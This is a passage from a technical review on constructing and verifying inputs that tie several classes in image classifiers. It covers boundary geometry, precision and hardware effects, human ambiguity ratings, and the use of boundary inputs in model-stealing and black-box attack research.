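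Gaps between logits are rarely equal in practice, and this inequality can matter more than k. With logit gradients as in the first case, the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the logits in S and their average. For logits of 10, 4, 3 and 0, the distance is 4.24 for the top two classes, 5.35 for the top three and 7.26 for all four. If every rival had a logit of 4, the distance to the four-way tie would be only 5.20. Most of the increase from 4.24 to 7.26 therefore comes from the lower logits of the added classes rather than their number.

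How the required perturbation changes with the number of classes, k, also depends on the norm. Suppose each colour value affects only one logit, with a gradient of 1. Lowering the leading logit by D/2 and raising every other logit by D/2 then ties any number of classes with an L-infinity norm of D/2. In real networks the gradients overlap, so a pixel change that helps one class can hinder another, and the required norm should again rise with k.

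### Measurements on random slices

In 2022, Fort and colleagues measured how much of the input space lies in or between classes. They started from a random training image outside the target classes and picked d random perpendicular directions. They then used the Adam optimizer to move the image any distance along only those directions, to bring the output close to a chosen target. They repeated this for many values of d to find the critical dimension, the value at which the search reliably reached a chosen probability, often 50%.

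Two flat spaces placed at random in 3,072 dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072. So if 50-dimensional slices are just large enough to hit a region reliably, the region behaves like a 3,022-dimensional flat space, with an effective codimension of 50.

The main test of ties used a ResNet20, a small convolutional network with over 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and targets that split the probability evenly among two, three, four or all ten classes. Results differed little across ten random slices of each dimension. The critical dimensions for several sets of two, three and four classes also agreed between two independently trained networks, so they aren't specific to one training run. Fort and colleagues plot the results for these sets but give no numbers in the text. For single classes, they report effective dimensions above 3,000 out of 3,072, so fewer than 72 random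 directions were enough to reach 50%.

These effective codimensions differ from the equation counts. Requiring a probability above 50% for one class is an inequality, so the strict codimension of the region is zero. Its effective codimension also depends on how wide the region appears from the starting image. By the formula Fort and colleagues use, a ball whose radius is one tenth of its distance from the image has an effective dimension of about 31, although its strict dimension is 3,072. The measure mixes size with distance and can't be converted into the norm of a perturbation.

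The 50% threshold also makes it hard to compare different values of k. For a target with several classes, the plotted probability appears to be their total, since Fort and colleagues note that it always sums to 1 when all ten classes are targeted. An output spread evenly over all ten classes puts 20% on a pair and 40% on a set of four, so larger sets start closer to the threshold. The loss is more informative because it also depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the target classes, but one has to subtract its minimum, log k, before comparing values of k.

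Averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks (ensembling) made regions between classes lower-dimensional and therefore harder to hit. It did the same to single-class regions. In small ensembles, their codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues attribute this to the nearly random orientation of each network's class regions. An image has to lie in every network's region for a class at once, so the codimensions add up.

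The explanation applies only partly to ties. If one network assigns all its probability to cat, another to dog and a third to fox, their average is an exact three-way tie, even though none of the networks is tied. Requiring a tie in every network would take three times as many equations as requiring one only in the average. Researchers who also want ties in the individual networks therefore need to check each one.

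No published study appears to have directly measured how the smallest perturbation that produces a tie grows with k on the same images and network. The slices measure dimension, and the ordered top-K attacks, whose norms rose steeply with the number of targets, require a ranking instead of a tie. The formulas above are the best current guide to how the distance should grow, but they assume linear logits.

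### Which classes lie near an image

The newest measurements of nearby classes come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones.

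Boundaries were close in many directions. On a normally trained ResNet-50, each of the first ten directions crossed a boundary within an L2 norm of 0.5 for every image, and the tenth crossed one within 0.25 for about 89% of images. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images. The tenth direction then crossed one within 0.5 for only about 4% of images and within 2 for about 81%.

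Paiton and colleagues measured how varied the classes across these boundaries were by calculating the entropy of their distribution for each original class. On ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes and raised the average from 1.52 to 1.70. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, it raised the entropy for six classes and the average from 1.59 to only 1.66. For cats, entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on the larger network. If these figures use natural logarithms, the rise for cats on ResNet-50 is equivalent to an increase from about 4.8 equally common neighbouring classes to 7.2. The overall increase looks real but modest, and the neighbours of a particular class clearly depend on the network.

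A varied neighbourhood offers more candidates for S, but those candidates may not meet near the image. Searching for directions at right angles also doesn't show how the boundaries are oriented. Suppose the boundaries with dog and fox are flat and equally close, at distance ρ, and their gap gradients are 60 degrees apart. After finding the dog boundary, the search can move only at right angles to that direction, so it reaches the fox boundary at 1.15ρ. Estimating where the three classes meet requires the gap gradients themselves.

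Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter, both near the images and between them. The linear distance formulas should therefore hold over longer distances on adversarially trained networks, which is useful because ties are likely to be further away there.

### Ties that split when the network changes

A slight change to a network can break a tie between classes. In Kiselev's planar model, described earlier, raising one class's score by any positive amount splits a four-way tie into two three-way ties.

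If we add a third coordinate w and subtract it from the raised score, the four classes tie again at w = δ. Image space has so many dimensions that a small change to the network will usually move a junction without destroying it. If the gap gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and every gap shifts by η, the junction moves by η √(k − 1). If some of the gradients are almost parallel, the junction can move much further.

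A saved image doesn't move with the junction, so it may stop being a tie. Allowing a tolerance helps, since in the planar model the midpoint between the two new junctions is still a four-way tie to within δ/2. But larger sets of classes need more tolerance, so one that suits pairs will reject many ten-way ties after the same change to the network. If the change shifts every logit independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, the highest and lowest logits of an exact tie end up on average 1.13s apart for two classes, 1.69s for three and 3.08s for ten.

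Kiselev's experiments on quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, show that this matters in practice. On a small digit classifier, 8-bit weights left every test prediction unchanged, but the boundaries on a two-dimensional slice moved noticeably. Kiselev also blended gradually from each quantised version to the next coarser one and examined selected points where the boundaries rearranged. These rearrangements occurred where three classes met, in 12, 34 and 17 grid cells for the three transitions. Kiselev also checked for rearrangements involving only two classes and found none.

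On CIFAR-10, quantising the weights to 6 bits reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but changed 5.3% of all predictions. Images near a boundary were the most likely to change class. Among those with the smallest gaps between their top two logits, 24.5% changed. These were near-ties between only two classes, so deliberate ties among several classes would probably be even more fragile. If a network will be deployed in quantised form, a test should create its ties on the quantised version.

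### More pixels

Larger images have more dimensions, but they don't necessarily bring the tie closer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with ordinary attacks. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The pictures were of vegetable seeds, of food, or made by ten image generators that the networks had to tell apart.

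The mean squared change per colour value that was enough for 90% of the attacks to succeed fell steadily as the images grew, both when any wrong class would do and when the attacker chose the target class. The L2 norm gives a different impression because it is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of colour values, which rises from 12,288 to 480,000. The table's figures are converted from the published ones for the most robust network at each image size. The first two columns of results are averages over all target classes, and the last two give the ratio of a targeted attack's L2 norm to an untargeted attack's.

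| Pictures | Typical change per colour value, in steps of 1/255: 64 → 400 pixels | L2 norm: 64 → 400 | Targeted ÷ untargeted, average target: 64 → 400 | Hardest target: 64 → 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 12.9 → 2.5 | 5.6 → 6.8 | 1.95 → 1.50 | 2.50 → 1.77 |
| Food | 8.5 → 3.1 | 3.7 → 8.5 | 1.89 → 1.62 | 2.34 → 2.10 |
| Image generators | 4.0 → 0.9 | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.86 → 1.97 | 2.54 → 2.55 |

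At higher resolution, the change to each pixel gets smaller, but the total L2 norm grows. Ties would therefore probably be easier to reach on large images under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and might be harder to reach under a fixed L2 budget. The food pictures give the cleanest comparison because the most robust network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every image size. For the other two sets, the type of network changed with the resolution.

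Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative increase in perturbation size from choosing a target class vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. The proof assumes that every class occupies at least a fixed share of the input space, so it doesn't cover exact ties, which occupy no volume. It also assumes that images spread fairly evenly over the space, but the researchers' measurements show that real images are far more concentrated. In their experiments, which are more relevant, no combination of original and target class was impractical to reach.

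*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) suggests that a single perturbation can meet a very large number of conditions. Fort looked for one perturbation that, when added to many different images, would make the classifier assign each image to its own randomly chosen class. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. The number of images that could be attacked at once rose with resolution and, for ensembles of small CIFAR-10 networks, fell as the ensembles grew.

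From these results, Fort estimated that each image has on the order of 10^100 or more confident class regions around it. Fort reasoned that, with C classes, a random change sends n images to n chosen classes with probability (1/C)^n, so a suitable change exists only if there are at least C^n regions to choose from. The estimate is rough because it treats the surroundings of different images as independent. The perturbations were large compared with 8/255, and their L2 norms were about the same at every resolution. The work is therefore evidence that heavily constrained problems have solutions, but not that ties lie close to an image.

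### Choosing the classes

Similar classes, such as cat, dog and fox, can be a good choice because they often have high logits on the same image, which keeps D small. Ordered attacks were also easier when the targets were classes the network already ranked highly, and Bayes-TrEx's failure to find a tie between the digits 0 and 7 fits this pattern. But two classes can be too similar. In the earlier example, closing the last small gap between dog and fox took a very large change.

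The table shows this for three classes, with gap gradients of length 1. In the first column of distances, the leader is 1 ahead of both rivals. In the second, it is 1 ahead of one and 0.8 ahead of the other.

| Cosine between the gap gradients | Distance, gaps of 1 and 1 | Distance, gaps of 1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.47 | 4.03 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
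| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

A cosine of 0.99 is ideal if the gaps are already equal, but otherwise it is worse than a cosine of 0. A tolerance of 0.2 or more removes the problem.

Class names are an unreliable guide to which classes lie near an image, especially after adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened the link between the meanings of classes and their nearness to an image, even though the changes to the images looked more meaningful. For example, ships that the adversarially trained network misclassified as cars had acquired patches that resembled wheels. It is safer to choose the class set S using the logits and gradients on the actual image.

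The distance also depends on whether S includes the original class, which only has to fall level with the others if it is in S but must fall below them by the margin κ if it isn't. Suppose the logit gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, the original class leads by 5, and the classes outside the tie are already well behind. Tying the original with two other classes then takes a change of 5 √(2/3) = 4.08, while tying three other classes with the original 2 lower takes (5 + 2) √(3/4) = 6.06. With κ = 0, the second figure would be 4.33, the distance to a four-way tie that includes the original. Results for the two kinds of S are not directly comparable, even at the same k.

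The number of possible sets of classes grows too fast to test them all on large classifiers. Ten classes give 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four. A thousand classes give 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and more than 41 billion sets of four. Requiring S to include the original class cuts the triples to 498,501, which is still a lot to test for a single image.

To choose which three classes to tie, a program can shortlist the 20 highest-scoring classes and compute their logit gradients. It can then estimate the distance to a tie for each of the 171 triples that include the top class by solving a 2 by 2 system, and run the full search only on the most promising triples. Because this method selects easy ties, its results will understate how far an input must move to tie a set of classes chosen for other reasons.

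Random sets avoid that bias but can exaggerate the effect of k. For example, one of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes may be particularly hard to reach from an image. A random S that includes the original class contains the hard class 11% of the time at k = 2, 33% at k = 4 and always at k = 10. The average distance would therefore rise with k even if set size had no effect. Adding classes one at a time to the same set, in several random orders, would let a researcher separate the effect of a particular class from the effect of set size.

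## Checking that the result is near the boundaries

A solver usually stops as soon as its tie test passes, often before anyone has rounded or saved the image. A separate check should therefore start from the saved file. This order puts the cheapest tests first:

1. Compute the logits and measure how even the output is.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary between each pair of classes in S.
3. Confirm the distances by moving the image until the label changes.
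4. Repeat the measurements with noise, lower numerical precision and many identical runs.
5. Run the image through a second network.
6. If the image should look ambiguous, show it to people.

An image can fail the last two tests and still be an excellent tie for the network it was made for.

### Measuring the output

Suppose a network assigns an image a probability of 34% for cat, 31% for dog, 28% for fox, 4% for wolf and 3% for everything else, and S is cat, dog and fox. The subset mass m is then 0.93. The entropy of q divided by log k, which is 1 for a perfect tie, is 0.997. The largest probability gap within S is 6 percentage points, and the least likely class in S is 24 points above the most likely class outside it.

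The entropy figure can be close to 1 even when the classes are not equally probable. A split of 50%, 25% and 25% scores 0.946, although one class is twice as probable as the others. In a ten-way search, nine equal classes and one with almost no probability score 0.954. The largest probability gap in that case is only 0.11, because probabilities are small when they are split among so many classes. The largest logit gap is therefore worth reporting too. It is log(34/28), or 0.19, for the cat image, but could be 10 or more in the ten-way search.

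### From logit gaps to distances

The next step is to divide each logit gap by the length of its gradient, the distance estimate introduced earlier. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies it to each pair of classes. For classes i and j and the L2 norm, it is

ρ_ij = |z_i − z_j| / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_j‖.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this by replacing the boundary with a flat surface that touches it. If the gap is linear, a step of length r along its gradient changes the gap by r times the gradient's length, which is the most any step of that length can change it. For an L-infinity distance, the denominator is instead the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

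An input's distance from a decision boundary depends on both the logit gap and the gradient of that gap, so probabilities alone can't measure it. With two classes, a logit gap of 0.1 always gives probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5%. But the boundary is 0.2 away if the gradient has length 0.5, and 0.005 away if it has length 20.

The estimate should cover every pair of classes in S, not just the pairs that include the leading class. In the earlier example with nearly parallel gradients, the input was about 1 unit from cat's boundaries with dog and fox but 10 units from the surface where dog and fox tie, so checking only the pairs that include cat would have missed the problem.

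Small distances for every pair of classes don't guarantee a junction. The middle of the thin slab described earlier is close to all three pairwise ties, but the three classes never meet. This is visible in the tie equations, where closing one gap opens the other. The step that solves all the equations together is −Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹g, and its length is a better estimate of the distance to the junction than any pairwise distance.

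The accuracy of a linear estimate depends on the network and on how close the image already is to the boundary. In the tests by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary described earlier, the estimate was well below the true distance, especially for images far from the boundary. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a more favourable result for networks of rectified linear units. On 200 test points that lay between the boundaries of two classifiers, the estimate was typically accurate, and it improved as the networks grew from 938 parameters to 6.4 million. Those inputs had only ten coordinates, so the result may not carry over to photographs. A finished tie should still be close enough to the boundaries for the estimate to work fairly well.

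### Confirming the distance by line search

A line search measures where the boundary is instead of estimating it. Starting from the image, the program moves along the gradient of a gap until the label changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last point with the old label and the first point with the new one. Twenty halvings reduce an interval of 0.01 to about 0.00000001.

The distance found this way is an upper limit, because the boundary may be closer in another direction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that the angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest boundary point tended to grow with distance from the boundary, so the search is most reliable when the classes are already nearly tied. They also found a few lines between images that crossed the boundary several times. A large first step could skip a thin region on such a line, so starting with small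 steps is safer.

For a set S of k classes, the search should look for all k labels. For each class, the program moves the image in a direction that raises that class's logit relative to the others, and records the distance at which the classifier first predicts that class. If every label appears within a distance r, the image is within r of the region of every class in S. The thin slab also passes this test, so it is still necessary to check the logit gaps.

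The same test works without scores if the directions are estimated from queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), a method for attackers who see only labels, estimates directions from the labels of nearby points. It searches for the boundary first because the guarantee for its estimate holds only there.

### Softmax temperature

Some systems divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This changes the probabilities without moving any boundary. With a logit gap of 2, two classes get 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 10. A high enough temperature can make almost any output look like a tie. A low temperature can do the opposite. At T = 0.05, a logit gap of only 0.1 gives 88% and 12%.

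Temperature also changes the subset mass. Suppose three classes in S have logits of 5 and seven outside classes have logits of 0. The three classes together have 98% of the probability at T = 1 and 54% at T = 5. The distance estimate stays the same because T divides both the gap and its gradient. Results should therefore include T and the logits, and comparing the evenness of two networks' probabilities requires checking that their temperatures are comparable.

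### Rounding and noise

Rounding to 8 bits moves each colour value by up to 1/510. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, this typically adds up to an L2 norm of 0.44. That is much larger than the distance to the boundary for an image 0.005 away, but rounding errors mostly don't point along the gradient. If they are independent of the gradient, the gap typically shifts by only 0.0011 times the gradient's length, or 0.023 for a gradient of length 20.

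A tolerance of 0.1 can allow for the shift caused by rounding. If the tie must be closer, a program can correct the rounded image by moving selected pixel values one step up or down. If the gradient is spread evenly over the photograph, about a hundred such steps would close a gap of 0.023. When there are several gaps, the program has to choose steps that close one without opening another.

A harsher test is to add random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to every value. When the gradient's length is 20, this shifts the gap by about 0.078, and an exact two-way tie stays within a tolerance of 0.1 in about 80% of noisy copies. When the length is 0.5, the shift is about 0.002 and the tie practically always stays within tolerance. A steeper gradient therefore puts an input with a given gap closer to the boundary, but it also makes a tie easier to break with a small disturbance.

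### Lower numerical precision

Networks often run with less precise arithmetic than their developers used. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four standard tools, then compared the converted models' decisions with the originals' on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. No logit differed by more than 0.0045, so the gap between two logits could change by at most 0.009. A change that small wouldn't break a tie with a tolerance of 0.1, but it could change which class comes first.

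Faster formats changed some decisions. One tool's default setting, which uses a less precise format called TF32 for multiplication, changed 9 decisions on the image classifier it affected most, and 16-bit arithmetic changed 26. The conversions to 8-bit integers that kept accuracy within one percentage point changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the image decisions. Accuracy changed less than the decisions did because corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. For example, one conversion of ResNet-50 fixed 102 mistakes and introduced 114.

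The label changes were concentrated on images for which the original network's top two classes had nearly equal probabilities. After one 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, 51 of the 200 images with the smallest probability gaps got a new label, compared with 10 of 200 random images. In a typical case, the original network gave golden retriever 14% and cocker spaniel 12%, and the converted one gave them 12% and 16%. The logit gap moved by roughly 0.4, four times a tolerance of 0.1. A deliberate tie starts with an even smaller gap, so it will probably need repair after an 8-bit conversion. Two conversions that differed only in the 256 images used to set their number ranges gave different results on 3.4% of decisions, so the test needs the exact converted file, not just the same settings.

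Kiselev offers two calculations for predicting the effect. Dividing the change in a gap by the length of its gradient estimates how far the boundary has moved. On a small digit classifier, the median movement was 0.002 at 8 bits and 0.029 at 4 bits. These movements made little difference to at least 90% of the test images, which were an estimated 0.18 or more from the boundary. But a movement of 0.029 is nearly six times the distance of an image placed 0.005 from the boundary.

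The other calculation concerns the predicted label. If no logit changes by more than η, a class that leads another by more than 2η stays ahead. So no class outside S can become the predicted label as long as the margin κ exceeds 2η, but changes within this bound can still break the tie among the classes in S.

### Repeated runs on a GPU

The same network can give slightly different logits for the same file on two runs. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order they arrive.

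Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how this affects points on a boundary. They used a two-class linear classifier and an input whose score should have been exactly zero. Over 1,000 identical runs, the score varied by about 0.9 billionths in either direction. When they simulated different orders of addition, the range was about 3 billionths. They then moved the input away from the boundary in steps of a trillionth. The label stopped changing after 700 steps in the real runs and after 2,400 in the simulated orders, so an input far enough from the boundary keeps its label. The ranges were wider at lower precision.

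They also tested graph neural networks, which classify items from their links to other items. The standard software for these networks adds numbers in an undefined order by default. For each of 100 trained networks, the researchers ran the test inputs 10,000 times and counted an input as wrong if any run misclassified it. On unaltered inputs, the networks classified an average of 405 out of 500 correctly, the same as with a fixed order.

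The effect grew when another program ran on the same GPU with a workload chosen to disturb the order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by up to 4.6% for inputs that an attack had already pushed towards a boundary. The average number of correct answers in their table for that case fell from 316 to 303, a relative drop of 4.1%. Both drops are modest, and smaller than the variation in results between different trained networks.

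Image classifiers are probably less exposed. In Rane's tests, a repeat run on a CPU reproduced every logit exactly, and running the networks on a GPU with full 32-bit arithmetic changed no decisions. Different hardware can still change the decision when classes are very nearly tied. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how one network can give the same input different labels on different GPUs, because the hardware affects the order of additions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found an operation that always gave the same result on NVIDIA hardware but produced three different outputs over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

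For a tie, the range of each logit gap over many runs is more useful than whether the label changes, since a change is unsurprising when the classes are equal. Some orders of addition are rare, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a thousand runs. If the range is far below the tolerance, the order of additions is not a practical problem.

### Trying a second network

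An exact tie on one network is very unlikely to be a tie on another, because the second network has its own logits and all k − 1 gaps between the tied classes would have to be zero for the same image. Suppose the gaps on the second network are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one gap falls within 0.1 of zero is 8%. The chance that two gaps both do is 0.6%, and for all nine gaps of a ten-way tie it is about one in eight billion. Real gaps aren't independent, but the chance still falls quickly as k grows.

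Small edits to a single network already break many ties. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, come closest to searching for a tie among any chosen classes. They changed images within a fixed budget to maximise the unnormalised entropy sum described earlier, taken over K classes (by default the K that the network ranked highest). They then edited the network and checked whether the images' labels changed.

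Edits meant to change the answer on particular samples changed the label of a single CIFAR-10 image 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. Bai and colleagues explain the increase with a proof that expected sensitivity, measured by cross-entropy, rises with K. A simpler explanation, that a larger tie has more classes that can take the lead, may account for most of the increase. If an edit put the tied classes in random order, the leader would change 50% of the time with two classes and 90% with ten. Both measured rates are about 72% of those figures.

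Independently trained networks differ from the original network much more than edited copies do. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *IrisFP* to recognise copies of a network. They note that independent networks tend to give a perturbed image the same label as the original image. So if a perturbed cat picture lies between cat, dog and fox for one network, an independently trained network will probably still label it a cat.

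To make their images survive changes to the network, they made one class the most likely and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. They tested this by comparing 120 modified copies of a network with 120 independent ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the modified copy matched the original's answers better than the independent network did in 89% of random pairings. The result depended on the modification, and for copies adversarially trained on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the figure was 55%, close to chance. The behaviour near a junction may therefore not survive heavy retraining, even when one class is given a lead.

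A transfer test should report the same four output numbers and the distances for the second network. A matching label is weak evidence that the input is also near the second network's boundaries, because that network may assign the class 99% probability. If the tie has to hold on both networks, the solver needs the tie equations for both, 2(k − 1) in total.

### Asking whether people see the ambiguity

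High entropy is a poor way to find images that are ambiguous to people. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella took the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy, out of 10,000, and judged only 18 (6%) potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 weren't valid digits, and some were clear digits that the network failed to recognise. The researchers relied on their own judgment, but they found so few ambiguous images that a few disputed ones wouldn't change the conclusion.

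AmbiGuess is a generator built to produce more ambiguous images. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, a network that compresses images into latent vectors and reconstructs them. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters of latent vectors, and vectors from the space between the clusters should give images that combine both classes. Using only two classes keeps a third from appearing between them. A second part of the network estimates how likely each latent vector is to belong to each class, which gives every image a label such as 55% for 3 and 45% for 8. For variety, the generator samples more from areas where small moves change the image a lot. For the test sets, it discards images whose two label probabilities differ by more than 25 percentage points.

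An image that looks ambiguous to people doesn't necessarily produce a tie in a network. Classifiers trained only on ordinary images ranked the two intended classes first and second for 32% of the generated ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous clothing. Classifiers whose training included ambiguous images did so for 95% and 87%. The researchers reviewed 300 images from each set and found few bad ones among the digits, but they note that realistic ambiguity isn't possible for most pairs of clothing classes. They didn't run a study with independent raters.

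The table shows four of the 16 supervisors tested. Each figure is the chance that the supervisor gives a random problem image a higher warning score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Supervisor | What it measures | Ambiguous digits | Adversarial digits | Ambiguous clothing | Adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | Evenness of the output | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
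| Dissector | Support for the prediction in earlier layers | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| MDSA | Distance of the network's internal activity from its training data | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The classifiers had seen ambiguous images in training, which helps explain why MDSA did not flag them as unusual. The contrast with adversarial images suggests a test for an image crafted to lie near several boundaries. Its softmax entropy will be high by construction, so entropy alone is little help in judging whether the image is ambiguous or adversarial. If its MDSA is also high, it is more likely to be an adversarial artefact than an ambiguous picture. This is only an indication, because the study used ordinary adversarial attacks and simple datasets.

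Only human ratings can settle the question. Raters should be able to answer "none of these", because the Mimicry ratings showed that images near a boundary can be unrecognisable. With 20 raters, the estimate of a true one-third share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so showing that people are evenly split among three classes requires a larger group.

### Common problems

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
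|---|---|---|
| q is even but m is low | The loss ignores mass, or the search stopped early | Add a mass term or raise κ |
| Normalised entropy is high but one class is missing | Entropy barely penalises one missing class in a large set | Check the largest logit gap and use cross-entropy |
| An outside class has the highest logit | The solver used only the tie equations | Add an inequality for that class |
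| Probabilities are even but logit gaps are large | High softmax temperature | Recompute at T = 1 and report the logits |
| Logit gaps are small but distances are large | The logits barely respond to the pixels | Continue solving for a smaller gap, or start from another image |
| The line search goes much further than the estimate | The boundary curves | Recompute the gradients and take more solver steps |
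| Pairwise distances are small but the joint step is huge | The boundaries don't meet nearby, or their gradients are nearly parallel | Change one class in S or accept a larger tolerance |
| The tie disappears in the saved file | Rounding | Adjust selected values by whole steps after rounding |
| The tie disappears after conversion | Lower numerical precision | Solve again on the converted network |
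| The label changes between identical runs | Varying order of additions | Use deterministic operations and report the range of each gap |
| A second network confidently returns the original class | The two networks have different boundaries | Solve the tie equations for both networks, or limit the claim to one |
| People see only one class | The tie exists only for the network | Search with a generator and collect human ratings |

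## Uses in robustness research

The label of an input near a decision boundary depends on exactly where that boundary lies, so such inputs are useful for copying a classifier and for testing how reliable its confidence is.

### Copying a robust classifier

In a model-stealing attack, someone sends many images to a company's online classifier and trains a clone on the labels it returns. Most of these attacks copy only accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also tried to copy robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when they have been altered to fool it. Providers usually make classifiers robust through adversarial training, which takes a lot of computing, so a robust copy would save a thief considerable money.

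The attacker sees only the target's labels and can't compute its gradients, so the method uses the clone's gradients to craft inputs near the clone's boundaries. Suppose the clone assigns an image 34% for cat, 33% for dog and 33% for fox, and the target labels it a fox. Training on that label shifts the clone's boundaries until the image falls on the fox side. If the clone had already assigned fox 99%, training on the same label would have barely changed it.

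An uncertain example, an idea from an earlier attack by Li and colleagues, is an input changed within an L-infinity budget so that the clone gives every class the same confidence. To make a high-entropy example, the attacker raises the entropy of the clone's output without a budget. Yuan and colleagues argue that high-entropy examples trace more of the boundary. A point where all classes meet fixes the boundaries only at that point, so two networks can agree there and have different boundaries everywhere else. Ten classes can have up to 45 boundaries between pairs, and each takes up far more of the input space than the region where all ten classes meet, because a point on it has to satisfy only one equation instead of nine. An image that starts between cat and dog can also settle on that boundary instead of moving to the distant region where all ten meet.

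To test this, the researchers copied an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. The table gives the clone's accuracy on ordinary images and then its robust accuracy.

| Objective | With an L-infinity budget | Without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Equal confidence (uncertain examples) | 48.8%, 14.9% | 48.3%, 18.3% |
| Highest entropy | 48.9%, 15.9% | 50.1%, 19.0% |

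Removing the budget raised robust accuracy by more than 3 percentage points under either objective, while changing the objective raised it by about 1 point or less. Most of the benefit seems to come from letting the inputs move further from the original photographs, perhaps because a tight budget stops many of them before they reach any boundary. The two objectives are equivalent as printed, as shown earlier, so the smaller gain may come from a difference in the code or from chance. The ablation is therefore only weak evidence that the entropy objective itself traces boundaries better.

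The full attack needs no photographs. A generator produces images that the clone assigns to chosen classes. The program stores these images, turns them into high-entropy examples and queries the target for their labels. The next table compares this attack with variants that use other kinds of query. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

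| Network | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.6% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 26.8% |
| Clone from high-entropy examples | 77.9% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 19.3% |
| Clone from uncertain examples | 74.2% | 34.4% | 39.3% | 14.9% |
| Clone from ordinary adversarial examples | 67.8% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 12.8% |
| Clone trained adversarially on the target's labels | 36.2% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 8.7% |

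The best CIFAR-10 clone recovered 82% of the target's robust accuracy without any adversarial training of its own. No single component of the image generation explains the result. Leaving out the ordinary image augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.7, and leaving out any one of three other components lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Adversarial images made on the clone with a budget of 8/255 fooled the target 24.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for an attacker with full access and 9% to 15% for clones made by three earlier methods.

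The attack's main limitation is the number of queries it needs. On CIFAR-10 it used 38.4 million, or 768 for every image in the training set. Halving that number lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 4 points and robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on how it was done. A service would therefore have to limit queries severely to stop the attack. Hiding the confidence scores would not help, because the attack never uses them.

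Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, use boundary inputs without trying to copy the whole classifier. They train a generator to produce images close to the target's boundaries, then search its output for an image that resembles a given photograph but belongs to another class. For generated cats, their loss averages the probabilities of all the other classes over the batch and maximises the entropy of that average. If half the cats lie next to dog and half next to fox, the average is evenly split between the two, although each image is near only one boundary. This works well for covering many pairwise boundaries without pulling the images towards a single junction. Moraffah and Liu report higher success rates than earlier attacks that rely on a substitute classifier.

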